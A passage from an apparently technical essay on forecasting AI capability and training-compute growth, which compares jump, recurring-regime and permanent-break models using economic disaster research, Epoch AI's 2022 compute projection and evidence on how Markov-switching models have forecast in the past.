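| 1 | 4.7 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 9.4 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 4.9 |
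| 20 | 20.9 | 19.2 | 17.4 | 26.7 |

Jumps widen the spread of outcomes early because the whole loss arrives in one quarter. Over four quarters there is a 14% chance of at least one jump, and a jump removes 23.3 points. A stall can remove at most 14 points in that time, even if it starts immediately. By 20 quarters most stalls have had time to cause their full loss, so the jump and regime models give similar spreads. The break model has the widest spread at that horizon because the lost growth is never made up and the loss keeps increasing.

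This comparison assumes that every jump is the same size. If jumps varied as much as the lengths of stalls do, the jump model's standard deviation would be 12.5 points after 4 quarters and 28.0 after 20. Downward jumps also suit compute in use better than the ECI frontier, which cannot fall. For the ECI, we could instead combine steady growth of 2.25 points a quarter with occasional upward jumps of 23.3 points. This would keep the mean and standard deviations the same but skew the distribution towards high growth.

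### Jumps and breaks as special cases

All three models are two-state Markov chains. In the jump model, growth averages 4 points in an ordinary quarter and −19.3 in a jump quarter. The chance of a jump is 3.75% whatever happened the quarter before, so the staying probabilities are 0.9625 and 0.0375. They sum to 1, so λ is zero. In a permanent break, the new regime's staying probability is 1.

*Predicting Markov-Switching Vector Autoregressive Processes* (Krolzig, 2000) proves that detecting the current regime does not help predict future regimes if regimes do not persist. In the simplest switching models, growth then behaves like a constant average plus non-Gaussian noise.

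Identifying a jump can still help if ordinary shocks carry over from one quarter to the next, as in Hamilton's 1989 model. Let α be the share of a shock that carries over, f the filtered probability of regime 1 and π its long-run share. For a forecast h quarters ahead, the regimes add this correction to a linear forecast:

(m₁ − m₂)(λʰ − αʰ)(f − π)

Suppose α is 0.3 and a jump has just cut growth to −19.3 points. An analyst who mistakes the jump for an ordinary shock expects 30% of the shortfall to carry over and forecasts growth of −3.6 points next quarter. The correction is 23.3 × (0 − 0.3) × (0 − 0.9625), or +6.7 points, which raises the forecast to 3.1 points.

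If λ equals α, the correction is zero at every horizon, so a linear model predicts average growth as well as a regime-switching model does, even though the regimes persist.

### Wars and depressions

Economists have had to choose between jumps and regimes when modelling national disasters. In 2006 Robert Barro treated wars and depressions as jumps, meaning large, instant and permanent falls in output. *Crises and Recoveries in an Empirical Model of Consumption Disasters* (2013), by Nakamura, Steinsson and colleagues including Barro, instead allowed disasters to last for years and end in partial recoveries. It used more than a century of data on consumer spending in 24 countries.

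In Nakamura and colleagues' model, a country is either in normal times or in a disaster. Each disaster year brings two shocks. One lowers consumption immediately and then fades, while the other permanently lowers the level to which consumption returns. In the 2012 revision of their working paper, they use 2,685 annual observations to estimate that a country has a 2.8% chance of entering a disaster each year and, once in one, an 83.5% chance of still being in it the next year. The average disaster therefore lasts about six years, though half are over within four. Consumption falls by about 30% on average, and roughly half of the fall is later reversed.

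Permanent losses differed greatly between countries, which the averages don't show. France's permanent loss from the Second World War was only about 7%. South Korea had a permanent loss of 48% from a long disaster that ran from 1940 to 1960 and included the Korean War.

About four-fifths of a country's disaster risk comes from world disasters, such as world wars, which affect many countries at once. A world disaster begins in 3.7% of years, and each country then has a 62% chance of being drawn in. In any other year, a country's risk is only 0.6%. A model of AI progress could separate industry-wide shocks from trouble at a single company in the same way.

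To measure how much duration and recovery matter, Nakamura and colleagues calculated the equity premium, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe short-term bills. They held investors' attitude to risk constant and changed only the kind of disaster.

| Assumption about disasters | Equity premium, % a year |
|---|---|
| No disasters | About 0.5 |
| Last several years, with partial recovery | 4.8 |
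| Last several years, no recovery | 10 |
| Happen within one year, no recovery | 47 |

Removing recovery doubles the premium, and then compressing the loss into one year multiplies it by almost five. When the whole loss comes at once, share prices crash just as consumption is at its lowest, whereas in a disaster that unfolds over years, they crash at the start and consumption reaches its lowest point later. People who expect worse to come also try to save more, which supports share prices. These mechanisms are specific to financial markets, but the calculation shows that a jump model can badly overstate risk when the real losses are slow and partly reversible.

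The estimates changed a good deal as the project developed, and the length of disasters remained uncertain despite more than a century of data from many countries. An early draft, listed under Ursua, Steinsson and colleagues (2008), put the probability of remaining in a disaster at 47%, which implies an average length of about two years instead of six. It also estimated an average fall of 19%, with two-thirds of the loss permanent.

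The later estimates imply an entry risk of 0.7% per quarter and an average length of about 23 quarters. In the illustrative four-state matrix for AI, disruptions begin almost three times as often and last only 2.5 quarters on average. Those values may suit training pauses and brief chip shortages, but a forecaster should model a major war as a separate disrupted state with a lower entry probability and a much longer duration.

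Nakamura and colleagues could estimate their model only by assuming that disasters follow the same probabilities in every country and period, which let them pool the data. Frontier AI has no comparable set of parallel series.

### Epoch AI's projection of a one-way switch

In 2022, Epoch AI projected training compute up to 2080 using a model with one permanent change in growth. Compute first follows the fast trend that began around 2010, then slows around an uncertain date towards its earlier pace, in line with Moore's Law. The argument for a slowdown is that spending on training cannot outgrow the economy by a wide margin for many years.

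The prior for the reversion date combines three scenarios, which differ in how quickly computing gets cheaper and how much specialised chips help. Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to the fast trend lasting about 8 more years, 20% to 12 years and 5% to 18. The weighted average is 9.3 years.

Growth changes gradually. At date t, the growth rate is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates, and the weight on the fast rate is

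w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)²/(2(R − 2022)²))

where R is the reversion date. Epoch AI describes this weight as one half at the reversion date, but the printed formula gives e^(−1/2), or 0.61. With an eight-year wait, the weight reaches one half about 17 months later than intended.

The projection for 2025 was that the largest training run would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP (arithmetic operations), with a range from 2 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI later estimated that Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, used roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is about six times the central projection for 2025, well above the top of its range, and close to the bottom of the 2022 model's range for 2030.

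An early reversion cannot explain the miss, because compute exceeded the projection. The timing of the comparison and the smooth weighting probably explain a large part of it. If the projection refers to the start of 2025, Grok 4 came half a year later, and compute on the fast trend doubles in that time. The smooth weighting also slows projected growth from the start. With a reversion date of 2030, the weight on the fast rate has already fallen to 0.93 by 2025, which lowers projected compute by a factor of about 1.4.

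That leaves a factor of a little over two. The simulations varied the growth rates and the reversion date but, as described, did not allow for the scatter of individual systems around the trend. The largest run in any year is by definition an outlier, so the range was probably too narrow. Epoch AI did caution that these were projections of past trends, not predictions.

The prior on the reversion date has held up better. A Markov chain with a constant exit probability and the same average wait would have given a 28% chance of reversion by 2025. Epoch AI reasoned from costs that the central dates were at least eight years away, and its later data showed the fast trend continuing up to May 2024. This supports using an exit probability that rises with time.

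Treating the switch as permanent makes long-range forecasts very sensitive to its date. Each extra year on the fast trend multiplies compute by about 4 instead of 1.5, and the model never reverses that gain. Moving the reversion date from 8 years away to 18 therefore raises all later projections about 16,000-fold. By 2040, the published range runs from 10^29.3 to 10^34.7 FLOP. If the fast trend could return after a slow period, the forecast would depend less on when the first slowdown began.

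### Jumps in the history of technology

Past technologies have sometimes advanced in sudden jumps. The research group AI Impacts looked for such jumps in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) to judge whether AI might make one. It measures a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equals. Grace's *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020) reports that the search covered 37 technological trends and found ten events that were clearly equal to more than a century of earlier progress. AI Impacts also lists 53 smaller or less certain cases.

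These counts show that jumps are possible, but they do not give the probability of one in the next quarter. AI Impacts says it did not select arbitrary trends or try to estimate the frequency of jumps rigorously. It was looking for discontinuities, so its sample probably contains more of them than a random one would. Even so, if the 37 records covered a century each on average, a large jump occurred only about once in every 370 years of records.

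The recent jump in AI capability was tiny by this standard. If reasoning models brought a one-off gain of 5 ECI points, that equals about seven and a half months of progress at the earlier rate of 8 points a year, while a century of progress at that rate would be 800 points. The 23.3-point jump in the matched example equals about a year and a half of fast growth. Evidence of century-sized jumps is therefore of little use for estimating how often jumps of a few months or a year occur, the sizes that matter for most AI forecasts.

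The size of a jump also does not show whether growth changed afterwards. If an invention both raises a technology's level and speeds up its later improvement, as can happen, a pure jump model would underestimate future progress.

### The forecasting record of switching models

Switching models tend to describe the past better than linear models do, but they often don't forecast better. Goodwin (1993), in *Business-Cycle Analysis with a Markov-Switching Model*, applied Hamilton's model to eight developed economies and found "only marginal improvements" over linear models. The model's regime probabilities did, however, closely match the turning points economists had dated by traditional methods.

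Clements and Krolzig (1998), in *A comparison of the forecast performance of Markov-switching and threshold autoregressive models*, tested two kinds of switching model on US GNP. Past growth determines the regime in a threshold model, whereas an unobserved Markov chain determines it in Hamilton's model. They found no consistent ranking among these models and a linear model, and attributed this to the instability of two-regime models.

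In a later paper, Krolzig estimated Hamilton's regime-switching model on data up to 1984 and used it to forecast growth from 1985 to 1996, up to eight quarters ahead. The linear model did slightly better overall. He then simulated data from Hamilton's model, so that the regimes were certain to exist. On these data the switching model forecast better, but only slightly and only over short horizons.

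The worse result on real data suggests that the economy had changed after the estimation period. Growth became less volatile from about 1984, and the bursts of rapid growth that used to follow recessions disappeared. A permanent break had altered the regimes. A regime-switching model of AI progress estimated on data from the first years of reasoning models could fail in the same way if a later method changes how fast and slow periods behave.

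Adding a third, high-growth regime helped Krolzig's switching model forecast output much better than its linear counterpart during the 1990–91 recession. According to his theory, the two models should differ most in the rarer regime. In the ECI example, the regime model's forecast for next quarter is 0.7 points above the long-run average when progress is fast, but 2.1 points below it in a stall. A test period without stalls would therefore show little of the model's potential benefit.

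The choice of test period may explain much of switching models' poor forecasting record. *Forecasting with Markov switching models* (2015) notes that many tests fall in the calm decades after the mid-1980s. It shows that in a symmetric three-regime model, a linear model gives the best forecasts while the middle regime lasts. But *Optimal forecasts from Markov switching models* lists disappointing results for exchange rates, unemployment and house prices, so the problem extends beyond output. Switching models have done better with interest rates, where some have beaten single-regime models.

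Misidentified regimes are another explanation for poor forecasts. Dacco and Satchell's *Why do regime-switching models forecast so badly?* (1999) shows this in a simple model of exchange rates. Even a forecaster who knows the correct model can do worse than one who assumes no predictable change, because a small error rate in predicting the regime removes the advantage of knowing the model.

We can calculate the tolerable error rate for the ECI example. Always forecasting the long-run average gives a mean squared error of 4.55 for the next quarter. Knowing the current regime reduces this to 3.08. The forecasts for the two regimes are 2.8 points apart, so each mistake adds 2.8², or 7.84, to the expected squared error. If the forecaster picks the wrong regime with probability e, the average is

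3.08 + 7.84e

This exceeds 4.55 once e is above 19%, so a forecaster who misidentifies the regime in one of every five quarters would do better to ignore regimes. Weighting the two forecasts by the filtered probabilities of their regimes avoids most of the penalty, and *Forecasting with Markov switching models* finds that allowing for uncertainty about the regime dramatically improves forecasts.

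Identifying the current regime more accurately has limited benefits for forecasting, however. *What Causes the Forecasting Failure of Markov-Switching Models?* (Bessec and Bouabdallah, 2005) simulated thousands of series from switching models. Some used staying probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85, as in the ECI example, though their regimes were easier to tell apart. The correct type of model reduced the average absolute forecast error by at most 12% compared with a linear model, and the gain almost disappeared by eight periods ahead. More persistent regimes gave larger gains.

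Uncertainty about the current regime contributed almost nothing to these errors, while failure to predict future regimes accounted for about 60% on average. This explains why forecasts are poor, but not why linear models do equally well, since linear models cannot predict switches either. The simulated forecasters had 200 observations per series, far more than the ECI provides, so uncertainty about the current regime would be a larger source of error in forecasts of AI progress.

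### A procedure for choosing

The first step is to look at growth after each unusual quarter.

| Pattern in the growth figures | Model it favours |
|---|---|
| One extreme quarter, then growth at the old rate | One-off jump |
| Several slow quarters in a row, then a return to fast growth, ideally more than once | Recurring regimes |
| A new rate that lasts for a decade or more, with a cause that is hard to reverse | Permanent break |
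| One extreme quarter, then growth at a new rate | A jump combined with a regime or a break |

A few quarters of data are often enough to tell a one-off jump from a change of regime. Suppose growth drops from 4 points to 0.5 and stays at 0.5 the next quarter. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the second low reading is about 15 times more likely if the stall has continued than if growth has returned to 4. If the standard deviation is 3 points, the ratio is only about two, and it takes four low quarters after the initial drop to reach 15 to one.

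Telling a long regime from a permanent break takes much longer. After n quarters without a switch back, the likelihood ratio for a permanent break over a regime with staying probability p is 1/pⁿ. With p at 0.95, the ratio is only 1.6 after nine quarters and takes 45 quarters, more than eleven years, to reach ten. Forecasters will therefore usually have to judge from the cause of the change. A change in regulation or a chip shortage can reverse, whereas researchers are unlikely to forget a better training method. But even a lasting method may speed up growth only temporarily if its gains run out.

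If the acceleration of 2024 had been only a one-off jump from reasoning models, ECI growth should then have returned to about 2 points a quarter, or 14 points over the seven quarters to September 2026. The actual gain was 24.3 points. With noise of 1.5 points a quarter, the excess is 2.6 standard deviations, which makes a pure jump unlikely. This fits Epoch AI's finding of a jump plus a faster trend. It is not yet possible to tell from the data whether the faster trend is permanent.

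The next step is to score the candidate models on data they have not seen. The forecaster can use the expanding-window method from Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves, forecasting one quarter and one year ahead. The candidates should include linear growth, because it has often been hard to beat.

Average errors alone are a poor way to compare the models, and Dacco and Satchell reject mean squared error as a test of such models. In the matched example, if the current regime is unknown, the jump and regime models both forecast growth of 3.1 points next quarter, so they have the same squared error whatever happens. But they assign different probabilities to each outcome. A gain of 0.5 points, for example, has a density of 0.080 in the regime model and 0.017 in the jump model.

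The log score, the logarithm of the density that a model gave to the actual outcome, captures this difference. The regime model scores 1.55 higher after a gain of 0.5 points, and the jump model scores 0.23 higher after a gain of 4. In *Forecasting Industrial Production with Linear, Nonlinear, and Structural Change Models*, Siliverstovs and van Dijk (2003) likewise scored intervals and whole distributions as well as single values. Their linear model's good results came from the single-value forecasts.

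Scores for fast and slow periods should be separate, because an average over mostly fast quarters hides how a model performs in a stall. The ECI series is so short that even a careful test will seldom show that one model is clearly better than the others.

When no model is clearly best, the forecaster can combine them. Starting from a known fast quarter, the average gain over 20 quarters is 66.0 points in the regime model, 62.5 in the jump model and 52.7 in the break model. With equal weights, the combined forecast has a mean of 60.4 points and a standard deviation of 22.7. Only about 6% of the combined variance comes from differences between the models' means, so combining them mainly averages their different spreads and tails.

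The forecaster can reasonably start with equal weights on the models, then multiply each weight by the probability density its model assigned to each new outcome and rescale the weights to sum to one. Only forecasts made before the outcome should count, so that no model gains weight from hindsight.

A weighted average suits a forecaster who thinks that one of the models is right but does not know which. If several mechanisms operate together, they belong in the same model. Nakamura and colleagues combined a recurring disaster state, permanent drops in level during disasters, and separate trend growth rates before 1946, from 1946 to 1972, and from 1973. However, they fixed the dates of the two trend changes in advance and assumed that investors expect no further changes. An AI version should also assign a probability to future breaks, because even a 0.5% chance per quarter gives a 33% chance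 of at least one break over 20 years.
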